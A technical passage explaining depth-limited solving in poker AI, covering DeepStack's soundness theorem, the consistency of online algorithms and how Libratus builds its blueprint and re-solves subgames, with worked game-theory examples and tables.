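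Brown, Sandholm and Amos used the method in a program called Modicum and generated the opponent's strategies in two ways. For the end of the flop, they used the blueprint and three versions of it altered to fold, call or raise more often. For the end of the pre-flop round, they generated ten strategies in sequence, each an approximate best response to the solution found with the previous ones. Even a few strategies give the opponent many options because it can choose separately in each situation. Ten strategies across 100 situations allow 10¹⁰⁰ combinations.

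"Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games" measured exploitability in a version of hold'em that ends after the flop, where the solver had to respond to a bet outside its abstraction. With one value per state at the depth limit, the solver was more exploitable than if it had rounded the bet to one in the abstraction. With 16 values, it did almost as well as if the abstraction had included the bet, and its subgame was about 10,000 times smaller than one running to the end of the game.

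Modicum needed 700 core hours of preparation and played on a four-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. It beat Slumbot by 11 ± 9 mbb/g and Baby Tartanian8, the winner of a 2016 computer poker competition, by 6 ± 5, with 95% confidence intervals. A version with only one value per state lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 10 ± 8. But Modicum used unsafe solving in the first two rounds, so these results are weak evidence of how it would do against an opponent who tried to exploit it.

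### Two ways to stop early

Solving with multi-valued states takes less computation because the solver looks up each state's values once, whereas a solver like DeepStack's has to query its network on every iteration. Preparing the values also takes less computation. Brown, Sandholm and Amos estimate that calculating a best response to a fixed strategy takes about a thousandth of the work of calculating an equilibrium, and DeepStack's training examples required millions of equilibria. However, DeepStack's network does not need a blueprint, and a more accurate network of the same size takes no longer to evaluate, whereas each strategy added to multi-valued states makes the solve slower.

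In 2018, Brown, Sandholm and Amos thought the evidence from poker favoured their method, multi-valued states, because DeepStack had never beaten a leading program. That argument became weaker in 2020, when Supremus beat Slumbot by a much larger margin than Modicum had, though with far more computation. Multi-valued states are still used. According to *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (2019), they were the key technique in Pluribus, the first program to beat top professionals at no-limit hold'em with more than two players. In their 2026 experiments with refined gadget games, Kubíček and colleagues used a version in which both players choose a continuation.

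The two methods can also be combined. In *Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubíček, Burch and Lisý (2023) turn multi-valued states into a value function by choosing, for each of the opponent's hands, the best continuation against the other player's range. Like DeepStack's network, this function takes ranges and returns hand values. Kubíček and colleagues suggest training a network on values calculated this way for random ranges, which would avoid solving millions of games. The network's accuracy would depend on how close the blueprint is to an equilibrium and on whether the set of continuations includes the opponent's best replies.

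## What does DeepStack's soundness theorem guarantee?

Moravčík and colleagues proved that depth-limited continual re-solving can come as close to a Nash equilibrium as one likes, provided that the value function is accurate enough and each solve runs for long enough. The theorem in the main text of their paper puts exploitability below

k₁ε + k₂/√T,

where ε is the error of the value function, T is the number of CFR iterations in each solve, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. A more detailed version in the supplement shows how the error grows during play. After one initial solve and d re-solves, exploitability is at most

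(d + 1) × k/√T + (2d + 1) × j × ε.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| d | Number of re-solves so far |
| T | Number of CFR iterations in each solve |
| k | Gap between the best and worst payoffs × number of the player's information sets in the lookahead tree × √(largest number of actions) |
| j | Number of public states at the depth limit, where the value function takes over |
| ε | Largest error of the value function at any public state, added up over all of a player's hands |

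DeepStack re-solves once for each of its own actions, so d is 4 if it acts once in each betting round. The shorter version omits d because it uses constants large enough for the longest possible game. There can be more than one set of equilibrium hand values, so ε measures the distance to the nearest set.

### The error from one re-solve

Each re-solve starts from an old strategy and a limit for each opposing hand. Ideally, the limit is exactly what the hand could earn against the old strategy with the best possible play. The proof's first five lemmas work out how much exploitability can rise when this isn't so. There are three possible causes:

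- **Limits that are too low.** No strategy can hold every hand to its limit, so even a perfect solution has to let some hands earn more.
- **Limits that are too high.** The new strategy may give the opponent more than the old one did.
- **An inexact solution.** CFR stops after T iterations, before it has solved the gadget game exactly.

Moravčík and colleagues quantify how much each cause can raise exploitability and prove that the total increase is at most the sum of these amounts. The increase is largest when the opponent reaches the subgame with every hand that gained from the change and none that lost.

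Coin Toss shows how the three amounts combine. The correct limits are 0.50 for heads and −0.50 for tails, and Player Two should guess heads 25% of the time. In the table, the limit for tails is always correct, the old strategy is the equilibrium, and Player Two picks the worst strategy that fits the description.

| What goes wrong | Limit for heads | Player Two guesses heads | Limits too low | Limits too high | Inexact solution | Sum | Actual exploitability |
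|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit too low | 0.40 | 30% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Limit too high | 0.60 | 20% | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Solver stops early | 0.50 | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Limit too low and solver stops early | 0.40 | 35% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The bound is exact here only because Player Two picks the worst solution each time.

The amount for limits that are too low and the amount for limits that are too high add up to at most the sum of the absolute errors in the limits. This improves on the bound by Burch and colleagues, which multiplies the largest error by the number of opposing hands minus one. Suppose ten of the 1,081 possible hands on the river have limits one chip too low and the rest are correct. The older bound allows a loss of 1,080 chips, and the newer one allows a loss of 10.

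### The error from the value function

During a solve, DeepStack has a strategy only as far as the depth limit. To analyse the whole game, Moravčík and colleagues suppose that on every iteration both players continue beyond that limit with the equilibrium strategy whose hand values are closest to the network's output. They then add the regret from before and after the limit.

Inside the tree, regret matching keeps total regret over T iterations from growing faster than √T, so average regret shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. Beyond the tree, the network can be wrong by up to ε at each of j public states on every iteration. These errors may not cancel, because they can favour the same action every time. The average regret from the network can therefore stay at jε however long the solver runs.

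CFR-D has a similar bound, but it gets its subgame values by solving the subgames. DeepStack estimates them with a neural network, so Moravčík and colleagues had to allow for values that no strategy would produce.

The theorem's condition on these values is slightly too weak if read literally. It requires only that the values be close to those of some equilibrium of the subgame. In the example by Kovařík and colleagues in which a player can give away 1,000 points, a value function meets this condition with no error, yet CFR ends up with a highly exploitable strategy. Schmid's thesis adds the missing requirement, which is in effect that the values must be counterfactually optimal.

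### The opponent's actions between solves

The last lemma justifies keeping DeepStack's limits unchanged when the opponent acts. Each limit is already the value of the hand's best action, so the opponent's actions don't increase the bound, and d counts only DeepStack's own solves.

### Why the errors add up

Each re-solve takes its limits from the previous one, without access to the correct values. If one solve lets an opposing hand earn three chips too many, the next allows that higher value. If a limit is three chips too low, the next solve may give up value elsewhere trying to meet it. Either way, the error carries over and the new solve adds its own.

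The initial solve contributes k/√T + jε to the bound. Each re-solve adds k/√T + jε for its own solution and an extra ε for the limits it inherits. Moravčík and colleagues round the extra ε up to jε, so each re-solve adds k/√T + 2jε in total. Adding the contributions of the initial solve and d re-solves gives the theorem's bound.

Šustr and colleagues write the bound as the sum of one solving error for each re-solve and one value error for each set of limits that a solve passes on. The last solve passes nothing on, so it contributes only its solving error. They also point out that subgames shrink quickly during a game, so later solves should contribute much less than earlier ones. In their own bound, for a solver that samples random lines of play, this would replace the number of re-solves with a small constant. Moravčík and colleagues instead use the largest k and j for every step.

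### What the bound gives for HUNL

With d = 4, the bound is 5k/√T + 9jε. The first term falls from 0.158k after 1,000 iterations to 0.079k after 4,000, so four times the computation halves it, while the second term, which depends on the network, stays the same.

Schmid observed the same pattern in Leduc hold'em and in Glasses, a small pursuit game. He let continual re-solving look only one step ahead and obtained the values beyond that from CFR runs of 10, 20 or 40 iterations. Exploitability fell as he added search iterations, then levelled off, and it levelled off lower when the values were better.

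Moravčík and colleagues do not work out the constants for HUNL, but their formula for k makes a rough calculation possible. A player can win or lose at most 20,000 chips, so the gap between the best and worst payoffs is 40,000 chips, or 400 big blinds. Even if the lookahead tree contained only one decision with two actions, the player would have an information set for each of 1,326 hands. This gives

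k = 400 × 1,326 × √2 ≈ 750,000 big blinds.

DeepStack's real trees have about 10 million decision points, roughly 5 million per player, and most of these points have at least four actions. The table shows how much a single solve adds to the bound in each case, excluding the network's error.

| Lookahead tree | k, in big blinds | Bound after 1,000 iterations, in big blinds | Iterations for a bound of 200 big blinds | Iterations for a bound of 50 mbb/g |
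|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decision | 750,000 | 23,700 | 14 million | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| DeepStack's tree | 4 billion | 126 million | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 6 × 10²¹ |

No player can lose more than 200 big blinds in a game, so a bound of 23,700 big blinds guarantees nothing. The bound is this loose partly because k allows for an error of the full stakes in every information set at once, although each hand is dealt only once in 1,326 deals on average. Weighting the hands by this frequency reduces the bound for a single decision to about 18 big blinds, or 18,000 mbb/g, which is 24 times what a player loses by folding every hand.

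The theorem therefore describes what happens as T grows and ε shrinks, but it gives no usable figure for the exploitability of a program that runs 1,000 iterations. DeepStack also departs from the theorem's assumptions in several ways, and some of the resulting errors would remain even with unlimited computing time.

### Few bet sizes

DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes in each solve. Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that this voids the theorem, but DeepStack needs small trees to play at human speed. The proof covers regret only for actions in the tree, so it does not limit what an opponent could gain from a bet the tree leaves out. More iterations would bring the solver closer to an equilibrium of the smaller game, which may differ from an equilibrium of HUNL.

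According to Schmid, the choice of bets affects both the actions DeepStack can take and the accuracy of the limits for its next solve. The networks are limited in the same way as the trees, since their training examples allowed only pot-sized and all-in bets. Even a network with no prediction error would return the values of a game with fewer bets than the full game.

Besides the river test of different trees, Moravčík and colleagues offer evidence from local best response. This method uses a program's exact strategy to look for profitable replies, assuming that nobody will bet again. They ran it against three versions of DeepStack that differed in the bets available for the next action.

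| Bets for DeepStack's next action, besides all-in | Result for local best response (mbb/g) |
|---|---|
| 1 pot | −479 ± 216 |
| ½ and 1 pot (standard) | −383 ± 219 |
| ½, 1, 1½ and 2 pots | −406 ± 218 |

Local best response lost heavily to all three, and the differences between its losses are well within the margins of error. Adding a few more bet sizes makes no large difference against this opponent, though a cleverer one might still find a bet that does.

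### Self-play values as limits

The proof assumes best-response limits, whereas DeepStack uses self-play values, which are slightly lower.

Lower limits affect two of the three causes of error. They make it more likely that no strategy can meet every limit, but less likely that the limits allow the opponent too much. Moravčík and colleagues found that the lower values were generally more accurate in games like poker. In one river situation they tested, DeepStack's exploitability fell to a low level as the number of iterations increased, with either kind of value.

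There is also a practical reason for the choice. Schmid and colleagues explain in their paper on Student of Games that a solver using a value network cannot calculate a best response to its own average strategy, because it has no strategy beyond the depth limit. On each iteration, the network computes values for that iteration's ranges, and Šustr and colleagues note that the exact values of an average strategy cannot be recovered from the values of the individual strategies.

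Schmid and colleagues supplied the missing proof several years after DeepStack. Their argument uses the fact that a hand's best-response value minus its average self-play value is the opponent's average regret with that hand. This regret measures how much better the opponent would have done with the best fixed strategy than with the strategies it actually used, and CFR drives it towards zero. However, the solver needs low regret for every hand, including hands that the opponent rarely plays.

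They proved that after D re-solves with self-play values, exploitability is at most

(5D + 2) × (F × (ε + ξ) + N × U × √(A/T)).

Here F counts the public states at the depth limits, N the information sets inside a tree and A the actions, while U is the largest difference in value between two strategies. The errors ε and ξ together describe the quality of the value function. Each re-solve adds the expression in the second pair of brackets five times, twice for the two players' regrets in the new solve and three times for the errors in the limits. With four re-solves, the multiplier is 22 for both parts of the bound, compared with 5 and 9 in the original theorem. The bound still has the same form, and the error from using self-play values disappears as T grows.

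For simplicity, the proof assumes that the next subgame was in the lookahead tree throughout the previous solve. This assumption does not hold for pre-flop solves, because DeepStack adds the flop states to the tree only for the last 20 iterations.

### An estimated range for the opponent

When DeepStack acts first in a betting round, it forces the opponent into the subgame 90% of the time, with a hand drawn from its estimate of the opponent's range. Moravčík and colleagues considered this reasonable because the opponent can only have checked or called since the last solve, which already covered both actions. The estimate therefore reflects the opponent's latest action, but the guarantee still fails if the estimate is wrong.

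In Coin Toss, the estimate would not have to be very wrong. Suppose Player Two has the correct limits, but 90% of the time Player One must play a coin drawn from the estimated range. The other 10% of the time, heads and tails are equally likely and Player One has the usual choice.

| Estimated share of heads among played coins | Player Two's solution | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 47% | Never guess heads | 0.25 |
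| 50% (correct in equilibrium) | Guess heads 25% of the time | 0 |
| Above about 53% | Always guess heads | 0.75 |

If Player One could always take the stored value, Player Two would guess heads 25% of the time in all three rows. Coin Toss is an extreme case, because Player Two has only one decision and a small change in the range reverses the best guess. In Burch's experiments with Leduc hold'em, forced entry reduced exploitability. Moravčík and colleagues do not report a separate test for HUNL. Schmid and colleagues later gave the estimate a weight of 50% in Student of Games and found that this improved play.

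### Clusters on the river

DeepStack's turn solves group similar river hands into clusters. Schmid explains that this was to save time and that the network's inputs use the same clusters. These solves don't use the network, so the error that more iterations cannot remove comes from the clustering instead.

DeepStack re-solves the river without clusters, but it uses constraints from the turn solve, so clustering errors can still affect its play. Moravčík and colleagues don't measure this effect separately.

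### How to measure the network's error

The reported accuracy of DeepStack's networks cannot be used as ε. Moravčík and colleagues report a Huber loss averaged over many hands and random situations, but ε must bound the sum of the errors over all hands in the worst situation the solver might encounter. On the turn, a player may hold any of 1,128 hands, so an average error of a tenth of the pot per hand adds up to about 113 pots. However, hand values are not unique, so part of the measured loss may not count towards ε.

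Schmid and colleagues argue that ε is also a poor measure of quality, using matching pennies as an example. Player One secretly chooses heads or tails, and Player Two wins a point by guessing correctly and loses a point otherwise. Suppose Player One chooses heads 50.1% of the time. Player Two's only best response is to always guess heads, which makes heads worth −1 to Player One and tails worth +1. A value function that returns 0 for both sides is therefore off by 1 on each, a total error of 2 in a game where neither player can win or lose more than 1 point.

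Yet these zeros are the exact values if Player Two guesses each side half the time, and this strategy earns only 0.002 points less than the best response. If Player One's frequency drops to 49.9%, the best response switches to tails and the equilibrium values swap. To keep ε small, a network would have to reproduce this jump exactly.

The newer theorem divides the error into ε, the total regret of some reasonable strategy for the subgame, and ξ, the distance between the network's values and the values of that strategy. For the zeros in matching pennies, ε is 0.002 and ξ is 0. This division suits networks like DeepStack's better, because they are trained on situations solved only approximately. But the bound still depends on the largest ε and ξ over all ranges and public states, and an average loss on random situations does not limit either.

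## Why do separate solves add up to one strategy?

A bound on exploitability applies to a complete strategy, but DeepStack computes its play one decision at a time. When the same decision comes up in a later game, DeepStack usually solves it again. The bound therefore applies to DeepStack's play only if these separate solutions all belong to one strategy.

*Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) sets out the conditions under which separate solves add up to one strategy. In the paper, an online algorithm is a program that computes its play during the game. It takes an information set and its internal state, which may include stored results and a random number generator's seed, and returns the probability of each action and an updated internal state. Because the internal state can change, the probabilities at the same information set can change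 from one game to the next.

### Equilibria that do not mix

The main example is a small game called Coordinated Matching Pennies. Player One secretly chooses heads or tails. A public coin flip then decides whether Player Two answers in situation A or situation B, which differ only in name. Player One wins a point if the two choices match and loses a point if they differ.

Let p be how often Player Two chooses heads in A, and q how often in B. On average, Player One wins p + q − 1 by choosing heads and 1 − p − q by choosing tails. Player Two therefore breaks even against the best opponent only if p + q = 1, that is, if Player Two plays heads half the time on average over the two situations. Many pairs of p and q satisfy this, and each is an equilibrium strategy.

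| Player Two's strategy | Heads in A | Heads in B | Loss per game to the best opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First equilibrium | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Second equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| A from the first, B from the second | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |
| A from the second, B from the first | 50% | 0% | 0.5 |

In the last two rows, each answer comes from an equilibrium, but the combination loses half a point per game. A program that solves the game again in each situation could play such a combination if its two solves found different equilibria.

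### Soundness over many games

Researchers used to assess an online algorithm by querying it at every information set, recording the answers as a fixed strategy and calculating that strategy's exploitability. PlayCache, a toy program that plays as Player Two, shows how this can mislead. It plays heads in whichever of its two situations it meets first and tails in the other. It stores each choice and repeats it from then on.

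If a researcher asks PlayCache about A and then B, the answers are heads in A and tails in B. In the reverse order, they are tails in A and heads in B. Both strategies have an exploitability of zero. But PlayCache always plays heads in its first game, so a Player One who chooses heads is certain to win it. No fixed strategy behaves this way.

Šustr and colleagues therefore judge an algorithm by its results over a series of games. An algorithm is (k, ε)-sound if, in any series of at least k games and against any opponent, it does at least as well on average as a fixed strategy from an ε-equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by deviating). In the worst case, this means

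expected average winnings ≥ u* − ε,

where u* is what the player wins per game in equilibrium. The opponent may also learn and adapt from game to game. If the condition holds from the first game on, the algorithm is ε-sound. PlayCache loses one point in its first game and nothing on average after that, so it is only 1-sound, although its average loss over k games is just 1/k.

For an algorithm that follows a fixed strategy, soundness and exploitability are the same thing. Checking the soundness of any other algorithm directly requires finding the best opponent in a game made up of all possible series of k games. The size of this game grows exponentially with k.

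### Three kinds of consistency

To avoid that calculation, Šustr and colleagues compare an algorithm's answers with those of ε-equilibrium strategies. They distinguish three kinds of consistency, which differ only in the order of "for every" (∀) and "there is" (∃). In the table, m is a series of games, s is an information set the algorithm reaches in m, and σ is an ε-equilibrium strategy that matches the algorithm's answer at s.

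| Consistency | In symbols | In words | Guarantee in games with hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | ∀m ∀s ∃σ | Each answer on its own fits some near-equilibrium | None |
| Global | ∀m ∃σ ∀s | All answers in a series fit one near-equilibrium, but another series may need a different one | The average loss falls to ε or less as the series gets longer |
| Strong global | ∃σ ∀m ∀s | All answers in every series fit the same near-equilibrium | ε-sound from the first game |

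Local consistency allows the losing combinations in Coordinated Matching Pennies. It can fail to give an optimal strategy even without hidden information. Suppose a single player can go right, which ends the game with the best payoff, or go left and then choose between X, which has a bad payoff, and Y, which has the same payoff as going right. "Right, then X" is an optimal strategy because X never comes up, and "left, then Y" is also optimal. But combining "left" from the second strategy with "X" from the first gives "left, then X", which has the bad payoff.

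In a game like chess, a program can prevent this by using only subgame-perfect strategies, which also play well in positions they would never reach. Local consistency is then enough for soundness, so a chess program can analyse each position afresh. Schmid points out that this remedy does not help in Coordinated Matching Pennies. Player Two makes no decision before A or B, so Player Two's own play cannot rule out either situation.

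PlayCache is globally consistent, since its answers in any series fit either "heads in A, tails in B" or the reverse. Such an algorithm wins at least

u* − ε − N × Δ / k

per game on average, where N is the number of the player's information sets and Δ the gap between the best and worst payoffs. The opponent can gain extra only by steering the game to an information set where the algorithm has not yet committed itself. That costs the algorithm at most Δ and settles at least one more information set, so it can happen at most N times. For PlayCache, the bound allows a loss of 4/k per game, compared with an actual loss of 1/k. In HUNL, N × Δ / k would not fall to 50 mbb/g until the players had played about 10¹⁶⁵ games, so global consistency alone would be worthless there.

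Strong global consistency requires one strategy that fits every possible series of games, as if the algorithm were looking up its answers in a finished table. Šustr and colleagues prove that a globally consistent algorithm has this stronger property if it is stateless, meaning that its answers do not depend on earlier games. A long enough series can visit every information set, and some near-equilibrium fits all the answers in it. A stateless algorithm would give the same answers in any other series, so the same near-equilibrium fits those too.

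An algorithm can also be sound without being consistent. If its average regret over k games is small, it is sound over those k games, even if its play in a given game does not resemble any equilibrium.

### Online Outcome Sampling

Researchers can mistake an algorithm that is only locally consistent for a sound one, as they did with Online Outcome Sampling. At every decision, this algorithm simulates play from the beginning of the game and concentrates its samples on the situation the player is in. Viliam Lisý, Marc Lanctot and Michael Bowling, who invented it, stated in 2015 that it converges to an equilibrium as search time increases. In 2020, Lanctot, Bowling and four others showed that it is only locally consistent. Each run approaches an equilibrium, but runs for different situations can approach different ones.

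To demonstrate this in Coordinated Matching Pennies, Šustr and colleagues ran the sampling algorithm separately for A and for B. They started each run with small regrets that pushed the run for A slightly towards playing heads half the time in both situations, and the run for B towards always playing heads in A and never in B. After a million iterations, each run's complete strategy had an exploitability of about 0.001. But Online Outcome Sampling uses only the strategy for A from the first run and the strategy for B from the second, and together these had an exploitability of 0.17.

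They repeated the test in Kuhn poker, where Player One's equilibria range from never making the first bet to betting every king and a third of the jacks. They nudged the jack's run towards the first extreme, the king's towards the second and the queen's towards the middle. If each run had stayed where it was nudged, the combined strategy would bet every king but never bluff with a jack. Against the best opponent, it would lose 1/6 of a chip per game, compared with 1/18 for an equilibrium strategy. In the experiment, too, the combination was more exploitable than even the worst single run.

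The experiments show that separate runs can disagree and that the disagreement is harmful, but not how often it would happen without the nudge. Šustr and colleagues defend the nudge by arguing that fewer than 500 samples could have produced the same starting regrets, and that the runs would differ anyway in where and how much they sample.

### How the limits tie the solves together

Continual re-solving avoids the problem because the later solves all take their limits from a single earlier solve. In Coordinated Matching Pennies, a program playing as Player Two solves the whole game before the public coin flip. It then stores what each of Player One's hidden choices is worth in A and in B. In A, heads is worth 2p − 1 to Player One and tails is worth 1 − 2p. The formulas are the same in B, with q in place of p.

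| First solve finds (heads in A, in B) | Limits in A (heads, tails) | Limits in B (heads, tails) | Only solution in A | Only solution in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0% | +1, −1 | −1, +1 | 100% | 0% |
| 80%, 20% | +0.6, −0.6 | −0.6, +0.6 | 80% | 20% |
| 50%, 50% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 50% | 50% |

The coin flip sends the program to only one of the two situations, so it never compares its answers for A and B. The answers still add up to 100% in every row because the limits for A and B come from the solve that covered both.

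In poker, the next public card plays the same role as the coin flip. DeepStack's last solve on the flop sets limits for every possible turn card. DeepStack then solves only the subgame for the card that comes, but its answer is consistent with the answers it would have given for the other cards.

Suppose the program's strategy for its decisions so far, together with some continuation, has low exploitability. Solving the gadget game replaces that continuation with a new one that keeps the value of each opposing hand within its limit, so exploitability rises by no more than the errors in the solve and in the limits. The program uses the new continuation for its current decision, and the same argument applies at the next one.

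The new solve need not reproduce what the previous one planned for the same decisions. In poker, the limits on a solve usually allow many solutions, and any of them will do. So the near-equilibrium that the program follows is not stored anywhere, even in its first solve. It is the strategy a researcher would get by running the program at every information set. Schmid did this in Leduc hold'em and Glasses to measure exploitability, but HUNL is far too large for this method.

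### Leaving out the limits or the range

Without the limits, the program would be doing unsafe solving again. In equilibrium, Player One chooses heads half the time, and against that range every answer in A or B is worth zero. A solver could therefore choose heads in both and lose a point per game to an opponent who always chooses heads.

The program's own range matters just as much. For example, in Kuhn poker, suppose Player One bets every king and a third of the jacks, and has now checked, leaving a range of 40% jacks and 60% queens. Player Two then bets, and Player One has to choose the frequency c of calling with a queen. The stored limits are −1 for Player Two's jack, +1 for the queen and +1.4 for the king.

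| | Limit | Value of the bet, using the correct range | Value of the bet, using equal chances for all cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player Two's jack | −1 | 1 − 3c | −0.5 − 1.5c |
| Player Two's king | +1.4 | 1 + 0.6c | 1 + 0.5c |
| Calling frequencies within the limits | | Exactly 2/3 | 1/3 to 4/5 |

With the correct range, only the equilibrium frequency of 2/3 satisfies both limits. The queen's limit holds in either case. A program that had lost its range and gave all cards equal chances would include kings that it would already have bet. Those kings would make bluffing with a jack look riskier for Player Two than it is, so the program might call with only a third of its queens. Player Two could then bluff with every jack, and Player One's average loss would rise from 1/18 of a chip to 1/6.

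### Making the solution unique

*Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2023) takes another approach to making separate solves agree. It starts from the version of a game in which players announce their strategies as they play, and proves that an equilibrium of this version can correspond to a maximally exploitable strategy in the original game. The player who moves later sees the earlier player's announced strategy and may choose any best response to it, including one that could be exploited in the original game, because the earlier player can no longer react.

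Sokota and colleagues remove the choice by adding a small bonus for randomness to the payoffs, which can guarantee that every subgame has only one equilibrium. In Coordinated Matching Pennies, the bonus makes 50% heads the only best answer to a 50–50 range, so a program would find it in both A and B without storing any limits. The bonus slightly changes the game, but a small enough bonus brings the solution as close as one likes to an equilibrium of the original. DeepStack and Libratus predate this result and rely on limits.

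### DeepStack from one game to the next

Šustr and colleagues call DeepStack and Libratus canonical examples of strong global consistency. Four of the paper's six authors had helped build DeepStack, and the classification fits DeepStack better than it fits Libratus.

Moravčík and colleagues describe DeepStack's strategy as "static, albeit stochastic". Its solver uses no random numbers, so the same hand, public cards and betting always lead to the same action probabilities. DeepStack uses randomness only to draw an action from those probabilities. Like PlayCache, which keeps its choices, DeepStack keeps its pre-flop solves from one game to the next, but each stored solve is identical to the one it would compute again. The order in which situations come up therefore doesn't affect its strategy, so DeepStack is stateless in the sense that matters for the theorem.

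So DeepStack follows one fixed strategy, but a fixed strategy isn't necessarily a good one. Any fixed strategy is consistent with an ε-equilibrium if ε is large enough. For example, folding every hand is consistent with one where ε is 750 mbb/g. The soundness theorem gives no usable value of ε for DeepStack. The shortcuts that break the theorem's assumptions, such as the small set of bet sizes, also weaken the link between one solve and the next.

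### Libratus from one game to the next

Libratus plays the early rounds from a blueprint and solves subgames later in the game. Brown and Sandholm report two ways in which its strategy at the same information set can change. When it solves its first subgame in a game, it can switch to a different set of bet sizes for the rest of that game, so that opponents have to keep adapting. Libratus also adds to its blueprint overnight. During the match against professionals, it computed responses to preflop bet sizes that its opponents had used often and that were far from any size in its abstraction. By the next morning, it had replaced its rounded responses with the new ones.

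Over a whole match, Libratus is neither strongly nor even globally consistent in the strict sense, because it can answer the same pre-flop bet in two different ways, and no single strategy matches both answers. If it chose its bet sizes at random and without regard to earlier games, the choice could be treated as a random step within one strategy. The overnight additions can't be treated this way because they depend on what the opponents did.

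Soundness can survive this. Suppose that in each game a program follows one complete strategy, and let εᵢ be the exploitability of the one it follows in game i. Whatever happened before, the opponent can expect to gain at most εᵢ in that game. Over k games, the average loss compared with equilibrium play is then at most

(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ) / k.

In Coordinated Matching Pennies, Player Two could follow the first equilibrium in odd-numbered games and the second in even-numbered ones, and lose nothing even to an opponent who knew the schedule. But Player Two must decide which equilibrium to follow before the coin flip.

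Libratus's overnight additions pass this test because they take effect between games. When Libratus changes bet sizes during a game, with some public cards already on the table, the limits protect it. Whichever sizes it uses, its solution has to respect values taken from the same blueprint, so the solutions for different public cards fit together even if their bet sizes differ. The protection is approximate because Libratus uses estimates of those values. Brown and Sandholm prove that errors in the estimates increase exploitability by at most twice the largest error.

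The bound also requires every version to be safe, but this is less certain for the overnight additions. Brown and Sandholm describe two kinds. In the first, the overnight solve also includes a default bet size, so the opponent in the calculation has an alternative to the new bet. The second leaves out this alternative, which they acknowledge is riskier. In principle, an opponent could bet a certain size with nearly all betting hands until Libratus adopted a response to it, then bet that size with only a few well-chosen hands. Libratus limits this risk by using such a response only while the opponent chooses that size most of the time. But for games in which it uses such a response, there is no proven value of εᵢ to include in the sum.

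## How does Libratus re-solve?

Libratus has no value network. During play, it always solves subgames to the end of the game, as Brown and Sandholm (2019) note in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, so it never has to estimate the value of a public belief state. It takes the limits on the opposing hands from its blueprint, which it replaces piece by piece during play.

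Brown, Sandholm and Amos say that solving to the end of the game takes too much computation in the first two betting rounds. Libratus therefore plays the pre-flop and the flop from the blueprint and normally starts solving on the turn. A separate module runs overnight to add responses to bets missing from the blueprint.

### The blueprint

Brown and Sandholm report in *Libratus* that the abstraction behind the blueprint has about 10¹² decision points, compared with 10¹⁶¹ in HUNL. Most of its bet sizes are simple fractions or multiples of the pot that earlier strong programs often used, and an optimisation algorithm chose some of the sizes for the first few actions. The abstraction gives the opponent more bet sizes than Libratus, which reduces the error from rounding the opponent's bets.

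The abstraction groups similar hands only in the last two rounds. The table counts combinations of a hand and the public cards, with those that differ only by a swap of suits counted once.

| Round | Situations | Groups in the blueprint | Situations per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-flop | 169 | No grouping | 1 |
| Flop | 1.3 million | No grouping | 1 |
| Turn | 55 million | 2.5 million | 22 |
| River | 2.4 billion | 1.25 million | About 1,900 |

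Libratus uses the last two rounds of the blueprint only to estimate what each hand is worth. It doesn't play the blueprint's river strategy, which is crude because it treats 1,900 situations alike.

Libratus computed the blueprint with Monte Carlo CFR, which simulates games instead of working through the whole tree in every iteration. In each simulated game, one player tries every action at each of their decisions, while the program draws the cards and the other player's actions at random. The program updates the regrets of the player who tried every action, and the players swap roles for the next game.

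Libratus's version also skips actions that have done badly so far. Once an action's regret R falls below a negative threshold C, the program explores it only with probability

K / (K + C − R),

where K is a positive constant. With invented values of −1,000 for C and 100 for K, it would explore an action with a regret of −1,100 half of the time and one with a regret of −1,900 a tenth of the time. The probability never drops below a set minimum, so an action can recover from a bad start. Brown and Sandholm used skipping for about the second half of the computation and report that it made the algorithm three times faster.

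Skipping also improves the strategies of grouped hands. All the hands in a group share one strategy, and each update moves it towards what suits the hand in the simulated game. With skipping, hands that a sensible player would never hold at that point cause fewer updates, so the shared strategy fits the remaining hands better.

Computing the blueprint took about 6 million core hours on 196 machines of a supercomputer in Pittsburgh. The whole project used about 25 million core hours, including 13 million for experiments and evaluation, 3 million for solving subgames and 3 million for the overnight module.

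### The first solve

When the turn card comes, Libratus builds a finer version of the rest of the game, with many bet sizes and no card grouping. It solves this version on 50 machines with CFR+, the variant of CFR used to solve limit hold'em. Libratus re-solves before the turn only if neither player can bet or raise any more.

Libratus uses unsafe solving for its first solve on the turn and safe solving in all later situations. In a note to their paper, Brown and Sandholm explain that they made this exception because unsafe solving often does well in practice and needs less information from the blueprint. In their 2019 supplement, they add that it usually gives strategies of low exploitability if the solve starts right after a chance event with many possible outcomes, such as the deal of public cards.

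Their own large two-round game is a counterexample, because unsafe solving made the best blueprint much worse even though it started right after the flop, which has 1,755 strategically different outcomes. The turn card has only 49 possible outcomes. No published test has measured how much the unsafe solve weakens Libratus in HUNL.

This exception also weakens the case for Libratus's consistency. The first turn solve uses only the blueprint's ranges, with no limits to make its answers for different turn cards fit together. In Coordinated Matching Pennies, a correct range alone was not enough. Libratus's limits take effect only from its next solve.

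Those limits come from a revised blueprint. Each new solution replaces the corresponding part of the old strategy, and the next solve takes its limits from the result (Brown and Sandholm, 2017). So in a typical game, the first limits Libratus applies come from its own turn solve, which started from the ranges in the original blueprint.

### Estimates in place of upper bounds

Earlier safe methods took their limits from a best response to the old strategy. A best response does very well against a crude strategy, so these limits are too high to rule out much. Libratus instead estimates each hand's value when both sides play well. The estimates come from the blueprint computation, in which the opponent must use the same abstraction and so cannot exploit the details it leaves out.

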